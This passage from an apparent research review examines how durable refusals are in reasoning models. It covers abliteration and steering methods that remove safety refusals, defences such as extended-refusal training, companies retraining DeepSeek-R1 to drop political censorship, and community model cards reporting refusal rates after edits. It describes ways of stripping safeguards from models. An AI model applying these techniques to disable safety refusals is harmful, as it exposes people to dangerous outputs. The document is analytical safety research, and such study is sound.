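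Both models in each pair have this design, so it could explain an increase only if the newer model restores more of the direction. Young repeated one directional method with a correction for this. Refusals fell by another 20 points in Gemma-4-31B but only 4 in Gemma-2-27B, which suggests that the newer Gemma was more affected. However, the correction also lowered Gemma-4-31B's average ability by 21 points, so refusals may have fallen further simply because the edit was stronger. In the OLMo pair, the correction shrank the increase for that method only from 61 to 57 points, so the factors explain little of it.

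Olmo-3.1 also restricts three quarters of its layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Nearly all of Young's prompts and answers were much shorter than that, so the limit itself probably had little effect. The Qwen pairs differ more because the newer models replace much of the usual attention mechanism with a different one.

Differences in safety data could also matter. The supervised training data of both OLMo models includes about 50,000 prompts from the same safety dataset, so adding that dataset does not explain the newer model's resistance. But the newer model may have learned from more varied refusals. In a small OLMo-2 model, Labunets found that varied openings make refusals harder to ablate. Young mentions this as a possible explanation but did not measure it. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the safety content of pre-training can also affect durability.

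A newer model might also compensate better for the edit. When researchers disable one component of a language model, later layers sometimes take over part of its role. Young did not test whether the later layers of Olmo-3.1 do this more than those of OLMo-2. If they do, the same edit would leave more refusals in Olmo-3.1 even if both models represented refusal the same way.

### Training designed to resist ablation

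Developers could also train a model specifically to keep refusing after ablation. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues did this with extended-refusal fine-tuning, which trains models on longer answers instead of short stock refusals. Each answer contains a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, and then a brief ethical reason for it.

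The three models they trained this way refused every harmful request in the test before ablation. Afterwards they still refused more than 90%:

| Model | Refused after ablation | Coherent answers after ablation | Knowledge test, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

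Ablation lowered the refusal rate by 70 to 80 points in ordinary versions of such models. The extended refusals survived even though the edit visibly damaged two of the three models, so the edit was not simply too weak to have any effect.

This matters for the question of RL because the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning. An extended refusal somewhat resembles a short chain of thought, since the model discusses the request before declining it. If a newer release resists directional ablation, that may be because its developer changed the form of its refusals, with or without RL.

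Other defences build ablation into training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav repeatedly simulated ablation during training and taught the model to stay safe after it. This reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% in a model with no other defence. Young describes a related method that removes the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals. It cut the success rate of attacks by about 95%. He does not report that the developers of any of his ten models used such training.

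These defences may protect against fewer attacks than their results suggest. According to *INSEP* (2026), which also proposes a defence, researchers had tested each earlier defence against at most one abliteration attack. Many defences are built around a single refusal direction, so Young recommends also testing them against optimisation-based methods. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem. *INSEP* compared several defences on a one-billion-parameter model, using a harm score (lower is safer). Their scores differed by as much as 0.83 under the worst ablation attack, but after brief fine-tuning on harmful examples, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one.

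## Company releases that changed a reasoning model's political answers

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, several companies fine-tuned it to answer questions on subjects censored in China. The search company Perplexity released its version, R1 1776, in February, and Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 later that year.

Such retraining can have three separate results. The model may answer questions it used to avoid, answer them accurately, and take a different position by default. For example, a model may no longer refuse to discuss a protest but still invent details about it.

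### How R1 avoids political questions

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 explicitly refused 2.7% of these prompts and gave a stock answer favourable to China to the other 97.3%, leaving its chain of thought empty in both cases. A count of refusals would therefore miss nearly all of this censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a similar problem in Chinese, where a substantial share of answers direct the user to official channels or give heavily qualified help instead of refusing.

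When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have put more effort into aligning the model in some languages than in others. R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated articles on the same subjects.

RL for reasoning doesn't produce this behaviour by itself. QwQ-32B, which also learned to reason through RL, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts. DeepSeek's chat model V3 censored 13.4%, but this exaggerates the gap between V3 and R1 because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored. In Perplexity's test, R1 censored about 85% of sensitive questions and V3 about 73%.

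### How Perplexity retrained R1

The news article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes Perplexity's method. Human experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, and the company built a multilingual classifier to recognise text about them. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, keeping only those classified with high confidence and discarding any that contained personal information. For each prompt, Perplexity prepared a factual answer with a chain of thought in R1's usual style. It then fine-tuned R1 on these examples.

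According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity found it especially hard to obtain accurate, well-reasoned answers and did not disclose their source. R1 could not easily supply them because it usually wrote no reasoning on these subjects. Training on answers without reasoning would also have been risky, as an experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows from the opposite direction.

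Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of DeepSeek-R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 censored answers in the data, the model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. Its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks stayed about the same. But the censorship spread to other political topics, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

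So ten examples can be enough to instil a political position, at least in a small model whose pre-training data may have included that position. Perplexity used 40,000 examples to remove such positions, but may not have needed so many.

### Perplexity's results

Perplexity's download page for the model, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 multilingual examples. Human annotators and model judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the share of censored answers fell from about 85% to 0%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30, and scores on the other benchmarks changed by a few tenths of a point.

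The company also released a retrained version of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives these scores:

| Test | DeepSeek's distilled model | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship of China-related questions | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
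| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.2 | 65.05 |
| Perplexity's internal benchmarks | 47.64 | 48.4 |

These scores do not show the loss in reasoning ability that some safety datasets cause. Writing the training examples in R1's own style may have helped prevent it.

### Independent tests of R1 1776

Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's online service and found no censored answers. This is good evidence that the model now answers, although all the prompts were in English.

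Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that compressing the model could bring back refusals. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version in its original 16-bit form and in an 8-bit form, which halves the memory needed by storing each weight less precisely. The 8-bit model refused questions in ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit model refused none of them. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running a compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Until then, some users had received a more heavily censored model than the one Perplexity had evaluated.

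Rounding could bring back the old answers if fine-tuning had changed each weight only slightly. Suppose the 8-bit format can store only values 0.0008 apart, and fine-tuning raised many weights by 0.0002. Rounding cancels the increase in about three quarters of those weights and enlarges it to 0.0008 in the rest. The average change stays about the same, but rounding adds a lot of noise, which may be enough to undo the effect of fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, the compressed model must still have contained much of what produced the censorship.

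R1 1776's accuracy is more doubtful. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of their prompts and compared its answers with those the original R1 gave when made to reason first. Two judge models rated the original's answer more factual in most cases, o3 in 62.5% and GPT-4.1 in 58.2%. Even the lower figure is about four standard errors above an even split. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

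These are preferences between two answers, so they don't measure how often either model was wrong. In the published comparison, no human checked the judgements against sources. Still, the preferences suggest that retraining got R1 to answer without making its answers as reliable as they could have been.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft wanted its model to answer more political questions and fewer harmful ones. *MAI-DS-R1* describes training the model on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from an existing public dataset. R1 generated the chains of thought and answers for both sets, so the model learned from text similar to its own.

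Microsoft then compared the original R1, R1 1776 and its own model on a political test and a harm test. The political test had about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and the harm test had 320 requests. "Satisfaction" is a score from 0 to 4 for whether an answer addresses the question.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts answered without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
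| Satisfaction | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful chains of thought | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics problems in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench, short token limit) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

The 99.1% for R1 1776 is persuasive because Microsoft had no reason to inflate a competing model's score. It also extends the result to languages other than English. The satisfaction scores are weaker evidence because they come from an internal measure of relevance, and a false answer could still score well.

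R1 1776 gave harmful answers slightly more often than R1, but a difference of 4 percentage points on 320 requests could easily be chance. Perplexity's training therefore changed R1's political answers without clearly affecting its refusals of harmful requests. Microsoft's training reduced political censorship and increased refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning can evidently change political censorship separately from safety, even in a model that learned both from the same developer.

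Microsoft also found that R1 1776 scored lower than R1 on all five programming tests, by 2 to 6 points, and on the Chinese mathematics problems, by 8 points. Perplexity had said that reasoning was unaffected, but its published benchmarks included neither programming nor mathematics in Chinese. All three models scored 73.3% on AIME 2024.

### Political censorship in the activations

Experiments on DeepSeek's distilled models give some evidence of how R1 learned its political answers. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave three of these models 1,455 prompts that the Chinese government would probably find objectionable. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of them, compared with at most about 5% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. They explicitly refused 25% to 44% of the 1,455 prompts, nearly always with an empty chain of thought.

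This conflicts with the results of Naseh and colleagues, who found censorship in no more than 0.3% of the distilled models' answers. The difference in prompts can't easily explain a gap this large, especially as Perplexity also measured heavy censorship in the 70-billion-parameter distill. The software settings may explain more of it. DeepSeek recommends forcing its models to begin reasoning, because they sometimes skip it, but Cyberey and Evans let them skip it. If Naseh and colleagues followed the recommendation, they would have suppressed the behaviour they were looking for.

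If the distilled models do censor, they probably learned it from the SFT examples they share with R1. At least part of R1's political censorship would then come from SFT, although its final RL stage could have strengthened it. In that case, R1 1776 would show that outsiders can overwrite values taught by SFT, but it would provide little evidence about values taught by RL.

Cyberey and Evans also found a direction in the activations that tracked whether a distilled model would skip its reasoning. Steering the model along this direction restored or suppressed the reasoning, depending on which way they steered. Rager and colleagues found an empty chain of thought in 96% of the 70-billion-parameter distill's refusals, but skipping the reasoning does not by itself cause refusal. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

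Even when R1 reasons, its final answer may omit information that appears in its chain of thought. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared the two on 99 heavily censored topics, and on nearly all of them the chain of thought contained more of the prompt's sensitive keywords than the answer did. Retraining can therefore draw on information the model already has.

### Removing political refusals without retraining

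Researchers at Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses models, tried to steer a model away from political refusals while keeping its safety refusals. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, adjusted the usual refusal direction to give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot on ordinary prompts:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_refused − μ_answered)

The two μ are mean activations, Σ is the covariance of the activations on answered prompts, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the means differ by (3, 4), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4. If we ignore λ, v points along (3/1, 4/4) = (3, 1). The second coordinate has the larger difference but contributes less to v because it varies more when the model isn't refusing.

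They tested three Qwen models on 340 political prompts and 100 harmful ones. They told their judge to count state-aligned answers and changes of subject as refusals.

| Model | Political prompts refused, before and after | Harmful prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80-billion-parameter reasoning model | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4-billion-parameter reasoning model | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
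| 4-billion-parameter chat model | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The large model kept its safety refusals in the best of eight configurations, but the other seven reduced them to between 81% and 92%. The large model also lost 9 points on an engineering test. The two small models allow a rough comparison of reasoning and ordinary training. The reasoning model kept 43% of its political refusals and the chat model kept 37%. This difference is small, especially given that the steering was not equally strong in both.

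Multiverse has also released permanently edited models. Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) announced R1 Slim, which has over 300 billion fewer parameters than R1. The company says it located and removed the weights responsible for political restrictions, then trained the model further to restore its accuracy. It supports the claim about censorship with example answers.

Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports that, on an internal test, the response rates of these two newer models became comparable to those of Western models such as Llama 3.3-70B. The edited GLM 5.1 fell from 42% to 38% on TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, but rose from 25.6% to 30.2% on LiveCodeBench. The edited Qwen 3.6 fell from 82.0% to 79.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 58.5% to 55.1% on a test of following instructions. Most other scores stayed close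 to the originals. If outsiders confirm these results, the political answers of recent models are no harder to change than R1's were.

### Whose viewpoint the new answers express

Critics can object that such releases just replace one developer's viewpoint with another's. Cyberey and Evans argue that model providers cannot avoid imposing their values on users, and this applies to Perplexity as much as to DeepSeek. Perplexity chose which topics to retrain and which answers counted as factual, and nobody outside the company knows who or what wrote those answers.

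eWeek, a technology news site, compared the two models' answers to a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer restated China's claim to Taiwan instead of addressing the share price. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American companies. The new answer is more useful to an investor, but it also treats independence as a scenario to analyse, which departs from China's position.

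García-Ferrero and colleagues reply that their method imposes no ideology, Western or otherwise, because it only lets the model use what it already knows. That defence fits steering better than it fits R1 1776, which learned from 40,000 new answers. But even steering has no obvious neutral setting, so whoever chooses its strength also influences the model's position. When Cyberey and Evans steered a distilled model's answers about Taiwan, it began with China's official position, acknowledged that the matter was complex under moderate steering, and recognised Taiwan as an independent nation under stronger steering. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly rejects the idea that removing R1's censorship would reveal a neutral model underneath.

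*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* presents a different defence, that retraining lets a model reflect its user's values instead of its developer's. This applies best to users who retrain the model themselves. People who download R1 1776 get Perplexity's choices, but they can still compare it with the original. The objection also matters less for questions of fact. An accurate account of the killings in Beijing in June 1989 is better than a refusal, whatever the political preferences of the company that retrained the model.

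How far the default viewpoint moved is unknown, because the developers mainly measured whether their models answered:

| Outcome | Perplexity | Microsoft | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at all | Measured | Measured in 11 languages | Measured for R1 1776 |
| Answering accurately | No accuracy rate on political questions | Relevance only | Paired comparisons by judge models |
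| Default viewpoint | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Similarity to one American model |

The last entry refers to another test by Naseh and colleagues, who used OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's reasoned answers closer to the reference than R1 1776's in 69.8% of cases. R1 1776 evidently did not just reproduce o3-mini-high's positions, but the result can't show which answers were more neutral, because the reference model's developer has its own values. A better test would use questions about disputes in many countries, put them to the model before and after retraining, and record which side each answer favoured.

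### What the releases can't establish

Each release is a single case without a control model. If Perplexity had also fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 answers about uncontroversial subjects, it could have shown whether the lower programming scores came from the political content or from fine-tuning in general. Training DeepSeek-V3 on the same political answers would have shown whether a reasoning model needs more examples than a chat model to change its positions. Neither company reports how the censorship declined as the number of examples grew, which would be the most informative measurement of durability.

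The developers also chose the tests for their own models. Perplexity built its training data around a list of censored topics and tested the model on frequently censored topics, so its near-zero rate may not extend to topics its experts missed. Companies are more likely to announce a successful retraining than a failed one, so the public record probably makes the task look easier than it is.

Few outsiders can run models of R1's size to check the results. Hosted versions make this easier, but they don't always stay available. According to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page, no provider on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models, had served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025.

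## Community edits of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Qwen3

Hobbyists and small groups also edit reasoning models and publish them on Hugging Face, usually with a model card, their own description of the model. Many cards give a refusal rate, but each publisher chooses the prompts, decides what counts as a refusal and picks the version to release, so the rates are observations rather than experimental results. Some cover recent Qwen models with the chain of thought switched on, which Young's comparison left out.

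### Early edits of R1 and QwQ

The first edits appeared within days of DeepSeek's release. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* dates that distilled model to 20 January 2025. Featherless' *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B abliterated* (2025), a page on a model-hosting service, dates an abliterated version by the publisher huihui-ai to 22 January. Existing tools evidently ran on the new model with little adaptation, but neither page shows how well the tools worked.

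The early model cards give almost no measurements. The only description in stepenZEN's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-abliterated* is a statement that no harm is intended. huihui-ai claims that its *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-abliterated-v2* improves on the first version but gives no refusal rate for either. Its card for *QwQ-32B-abliterated* describes a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and also reports no test. A refusal rate for QwQ would have been especially useful because, unlike the R1 distills, it was itself trained with RL.

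A small group called DuoNeural gives a fuller description in *Archon-R1-32B*, but doesn't report a test either. According to the group, the unedited 32-billion-parameter distill would work through a problem and then refuse to finish, and its reasoning became more complete after the edit. Such late refusals would differ from what Yamaguchi and colleagues found in a smaller distill, where the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model refused.

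### A model with few refusals to remove

DuoNeural also edited the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distill, and this time tested the original first. Featherless' *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-Abliterated* (2026) reports that the unedited model complied with every harmful request in the group's test. DuoNeural concluded that RL for accurate reasoning does not in itself teach a model to refuse, which is plausible but can't be tested on a distilled model.

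Other tests of the same distill found refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted refusals on 29.8% of 487 prompts before any edit. Featherless' *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B abliterated obliteratus* describes a version that Young edited for his earlier comparison of abliteration tools. That version still refused 50 of 100 prompts. An edited model can refuse more often than an unedited one if its test is harder, so these results don't contradict each other.

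DuoNeural's test may also have been very small. Featherless does not give the number of prompts, but DuoNeural used three to five per model in related tests. A model that refuses 30% of such requests would answer all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

### Qwen3 and its two modes

Qwen3 can answer with or without a chain of thought, which made it awkward to edit. Maxime Labonne, who publishes as mlabonne, abliterated six sizes of the model, from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, according to his model card for *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*. In the card for *Qwen3-8B-abliterated*, he reports that no single approach suited every size and that the reasoning mode interfered with refusals in the non-reasoning mode.

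One possible explanation is that refusals with and without reasoning depend on different directions, which would fit the results of Nguyen and colleagues and of Yamaguchi and colleagues. An edit that suits one mode may therefore miss part of what produces refusals in the other. Labonne aimed for a model that accepted more than 90% of harmful requests and stayed coherent. He tested this with a word list and a classifier, but his model card doesn't give the results.

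huihui-ai's *Qwen3-14B-abliterated* does include a before-and-after test. The edited model "passed" all 320 harmful prompts, meaning that the test program detected no refusal, but the unedited model had already passed 246. The edit can account for at most the other 74. The test log also shows that the program processed all 320 prompts in 143 seconds, or less than half a second each, so it probably read only the opening of each output. If the chain of thought was on, that opening came long before any final answer. huihui-ai warns that the test is "only a simple judgment".

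DuoNeural's Qwen3 edits may have had no effect at all. In DuoNeural's *Qwen3-8B Abliterated* (2026) and *Qwen3-14B Abliterated* (2026), the model complied with four of five harmful requests both before and after the edit. The KL divergence from the original was about 0.00000016 for the 8-billion-parameter model, over half a million times smaller than the limit Young allowed. DuoNeural nevertheless credits the edit with making the model's answers comply while its reasoning still raised safety concerns. The unedited model may have done the same, but DuoNeural gives no figure for it.

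### Different results from one model

Qwen3.8-27B, the newer model in one of Young's pairs, is a better case to study because several people edited it and measured the outcome. Five of the edits used directional methods: *Qwen3.8 27B Abliterated* (windowsxp811203), *Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored* (dancinlab, copied from a release by the company OrcaRouter), *Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored* (Coletti), *Qwen3.8-27B-abliterated* (hotdogs) and *Qwen3.8 27B absolute heresy*. Two used fine-tuning: *Qwen3.8 27B abliterated* (wangzhang) and *Qwen3.8-27B-Abliterated-SFT* (jenerallee78).

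The table gives one main test from each card. The chain of thought was off in every test whose card states the mode. Heretic is Weidmann's abliteration tool, which also counts refusals.

| Publisher or release | Method | Harmful prompts | Refused before | Refused after | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| windowsxp811203 | Ablation | 520 | 99% | 0.2% | Keywords |
| dancinlab | Ablation | 100 | 99% | 0% | Opening phrases |
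| *Qwen3.8 27B absolute heresy* | Ablation | 101 | 100% | 2% | Heretic |
| Coletti | Ablation | 100 | 98% | 12% | Heretic |
| hotdogs | Ablation | 100 | 98% | 39% | Heretic |
| jenerallee78 | Fine-tuning | 400 | 76% (of 100 prompts) | 8% | Model judge |
| wangzhang | Fine-tuning | 100 | Not reported | 19% | Model judge |

A high refusal rate after editing can reflect the publisher's choice of edit rather than the difficulty of removing refusals. The publisher hotdogs chose a mild edit to protect the model's abilities, and found that stronger edits left at most one refusal in a test of 20 prompts.

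Two publishers report resistance to refusal ablation. One of them, wangzhang, tried removing a refusal direction from Qwen3.8 in three separate runs, and the model still refused all 100 prompts each time. He concludes that Qwen3.8 recomputes its refusals as it generates text, as he believes gpt-oss does, so he turned to fine-tuning. This would be important evidence for durable refusals if he is right, but five other publishers removed most of Qwen3.8's refusals with directional edits. An earlier wangzhang release, also made with directional edits, refused 14 of 100 prompts, though he cautions that the two releases were tested on different prompts.

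In the second report, hotdogs found that a Heretic run left 97 of 100 refusals, and attributed this to parts of the network that the tool had not edited. Coletti and the publisher of *absolute heresy* used Heretic on the same model and reduced refusals to 12 and 2, respectively. The versions or settings may have differed. One person's failed edit is weak evidence that a model's refusals are durable, because someone else may succeed with a slightly different edit.

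### Refusals with the chain of thought on

The cards disagree most about whether an edited model reasons its way back to a refusal. Two of them give refusal rates in both modes, before and after the edit:

| Test | Chain of thought | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| windowsxp811203, AdvBench (520 prompts) | Off | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| | On | 48.3% | 0% |
| windowsxp811203, HarmBench (393 prompts) | Off | 98.5% | 11.5% |
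| | On | 21.1% | 0% |
| dancinlab, AdvBench (100 prompts off, 60 on) | Off | 99.0% | 0% |
| | On | 66.7% | 1.7% |
| dancinlab, HarmBench (150 prompts off, 60 on) | Off | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| | On | 46.7% | 0% |

On these figures, the unedited model refused far less when it reasoned first, and the edited model hardly refused at all. The first result fits Latif and colleagues' finding that switching on the chain of thought made small Qwen3 models less safe. However, both publishers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss many of a reasoning model's refusals. Outputs that hit the token limit before reaching an answer could also have been counted as non-refusals, and neither card includes a count of such outputs.

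Others found more refusals with the chain of thought on. The version history in *Qwen3.8 27B OBLITERATED* lists a second version that still refused in thinking mode and a third that did not. jenerallee78 reports that reasoning made the edited model more inclined to refuse borderline requests. His numbers for ordinary harmful requests are inconclusive. Of 100 outputs with reasoning on, 34 were complete answers, 5 were refusals and 61 hit the token limit. The judge found that 29 of those 61 had already given the user what they asked for. Depending on how the other 32 would have ended, the refusal rate could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The rate was 8% on a larger test with reasoning off.

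Coletti measured refusals only with reasoning off and warns that turning it on could raise or lower the refusal rate. The evidence for the other edits currently has much the same limitation.

### How counts go wrong

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of errors in counting refusals. On their 50 hand-labelled answers from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a phrase search found only 36% of the refusals but mislabelled none of the other answers as refusals. The safety model they used instead found 84% of the refusals but also mislabelled 12% of the other answers.

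If R is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that a method recognises and f the share of other answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

measured rate = sR + f(1 − R)

If a model refuses half of all requests, phrase matching would give a refusal rate of 18% and the safety model 48%. If it refuses only 10%, they would give 3.6% and 19.2%. So a model judge can be far more accurate overall and still overestimate refusals in a heavily edited model, which makes few real refusals. The error rates will differ for other models and judges.

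Phrase matching can also flag compliant answers as refusals. windowsxp811203 inspected all 45 HarmBench answers that the keyword search had flagged after the edit and judged most to be compliant. When asked for a passage from a novel, the model had written prose in which the narrator "cannot quite remember" something. In other cases, it declined in its first sentence but then supplied the text.

The opposite problem is an answer that neither refuses nor helps. In *Qwen3.5 9B abliterated*, darkengross found that ablation removed the model's refusal phrases, so a keyword count would have rated the edit a success. But a safety classifier judged that only 8.7% of the model's answers to 150 harmful prompts provided the harmful content, and most of the rest deflected. The figure rose to 99.3% after fine-tuning on compliant answers.

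Broken output also makes refusal rates hard to compare. Another release, *Qwen3.5 9B abliterated*, answered 13 of 18 test prompts after three rounds of ablation but produced gibberish for all 18 after a fourth. A phrase search would find no refusals in that gibberish because it contains no apologies. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B — Abliterated*, wangzhang instead has a model judge count garbled text as refusal. If an edited model refuses 20 of 100 requests, writes nonsense for 30 and answers 50, its refusal rate is 20% by phrase search and 50% by wangzhang's method.

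wangzhang also warns that many publishers check only the first 30 to 50 tokens, which misses refusals that come later, and use prompts that are too easy. He advises scepticism towards scores such as 0.7%. The card for *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-abliterated*, made with his own tool, advertises 0.5%.

Refusals are harder to count in reasoning models, because a chain of thought may discuss harm and apologies before the model complies. hotdogs found that such words inflate the refusal count when a program reads the first 100 tokens. Rootkit7, in *Qwen3.6 35B A3B abliterated*, therefore removed the reasoning before counting and found that the model still refused 15.6% of requests. He suggests that the model's mixture-of-experts design makes it harder to edit. But wangzhang reported a 7% refusal rate for an edit of the same original model, using different prompts and a different editing method.

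jenerallee78 went further than most by testing five other people's edits of Qwen3.8-27B alongside his own, with the same prompts and judge. Refusals fell by 58 to 76 percentage points. Outputs that the judge called invalid, mostly because they rambled on to the token limit, rose by 36 to 67 points in the other edits but hardly at all in his. In huihui-ai's version, refusals fell by 75 points while complete, useful answers rose by only 8. Yet if answers that ran past the limit also count, that version gave substantive help on 91 of 100 prompts, about the same as his own.

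His comparison favours finishing an answer, which he deliberately trained his model to do, and his judge was itself an abliterated model. The model complied with 73% of 400 requests according to an official HarmBench classifier, compared with 83% according to his own judge. He also discloses that the model answered one borderline request under a minimal system prompt but refused it inside a coding tool. Asking for fewer than four lines was enough to bring back the refusal, so a refusal rate depends on the setting as well as the model's weights.

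### Failed edits and missing baselines

Publishers normally release their best attempt. Unusually, the model card for *absolute heresy* lists 17 of at least 377 trials and marks the one its publisher chose. Those 17 left between 1 and 101 refusals out of 101. Coletti ran 200 trials and released the one with the fewest refusals.

Choosing the edit with the lowest refusal count also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose 20 edits each have a true refusal rate of 15%. On 100 prompts, their counts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.6, and the lowest would typically be about 8. Testing the chosen edit on new prompts would correct this. RobinsonLabs ran a similar test on an edit of Qwen3.8-27B and found an 8% refusal rate both on held-out prompts and on the prompts used to make the edit. But the held-out test had only 40 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly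 be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

People rarely publish attempts that failed altogether, so the public model cards are probably skewed towards success, as the company releases are. One exception is wangzhang, and jenerallee78 mentions four failed weight edits and a failed attempt with GRPO. OpenAI did remove refusals from gpt-oss-120b with RL, but it used far greater resources.

A low refusal rate after an edit means little without a baseline, as DuoNeural's and huihui-ai's Qwen3 tests show. Baselines also depend on the prompts. RobinsonLabs found that unedited Qwen3.8-27B refused all 40 held-out prompts, while a second release named *Qwen3.8 27B Abliterated* reports that the unedited model refused 283 of 450, or 63%. Both edits left few or no refusals, but the second started from a much lower rate.

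### Fine-tuning after ablation

Many community models combine edits by several people. One person ablates a model and another fine-tunes it for fiction, role-play or a new style of reasoning, which can undo the ablation. In one reported case, a publisher fine-tuned an ablated Qwen3.6-27B on data that included reasoning written by Claude Opus, a safety-trained Anthropic model. The model card still listed the earlier figure of 4 refusals in 100. A later editor, who wanted the model for fiction, found that the fine-tuned version refused 17 of 100 prompts and attributed the increase to training on an aligned model's outputs.

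The explanation is plausible, because Glass and colleagues found that ordinary SFT restored most of an ablated Qwen3-14B's refusals even though only about 0.1% of the training examples contained a refusal. But the 17 refusals came from the later editor's own fiction prompts, while the 4 came from a standard set of harmful requests. Nobody tried the fiction prompts on the ablated model before the fine-tuning, so it may already have refused them.

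dancinlab gives a similar warning that fine-tuning on safety-aligned data can partly restore refusals, and expects neutral data to leave the edit intact, but reports no test of either. The results of Glass and colleagues suggest that a dataset would have to be very clean to count as neutral.

It isn't always clear from these cards whether a figure was measured before or after fine-tuning. The card for *Qwen3.6 27B Heretic2 Thinking*, a fine-tune, lists 4 refusals in 100, down from 99, under "Heretic Stats". According to a note there, the KL divergence compares the ablated model with the original, so the refusal count may also predate the fine-tuning. The stage is clear in *Qwen3.5-9B, manumit v2*, where yethdev reports results for the finished model next to the original's. He had ablated the model and then trained it on ordinary data to repair the damage.

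Fine-tuning for another purpose does not necessarily remove refusals. According to *Qwopus3.6 27B v2 abliterated*, a community reasoning model built on Qwen refused 100% of test requests before refusal ablation and 8% after. These model cards report results for refusals and ability, so they can't show whether fine-tuning a model for role-play or a new default character also changed the positions it takes.

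### Where the reports agree

Every model card for an edited Qwen3.8-27B that includes a baseline of at least 100 prompts reports a large fall in refusals, whether the publisher used ablation or fine-tuning. The publishers also report that their edits barely affected general knowledge. On MMLU, the versions released by windowsxp811203, dancinlab, Coletti, hotdogs and jenerallee78 scored within about 2 percentage points of the original.

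Tests that require longer answers are less reliable. darkengross reports that the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B scored higher overall than the original, but the gain comes entirely from school mathematics, where the score rose from 34.5% to 83.0%. The average on the other three tests fell by about 10 points. A token limit may explain the rise, if the original model more often reached the limit before finishing its answer. windowsxp811203 saw this happen with Qwen3.8-27B. With a short limit, the original scored 68% and the edited model 81.5% on the same mathematics test, but both scored 96.5% with a longer limit.

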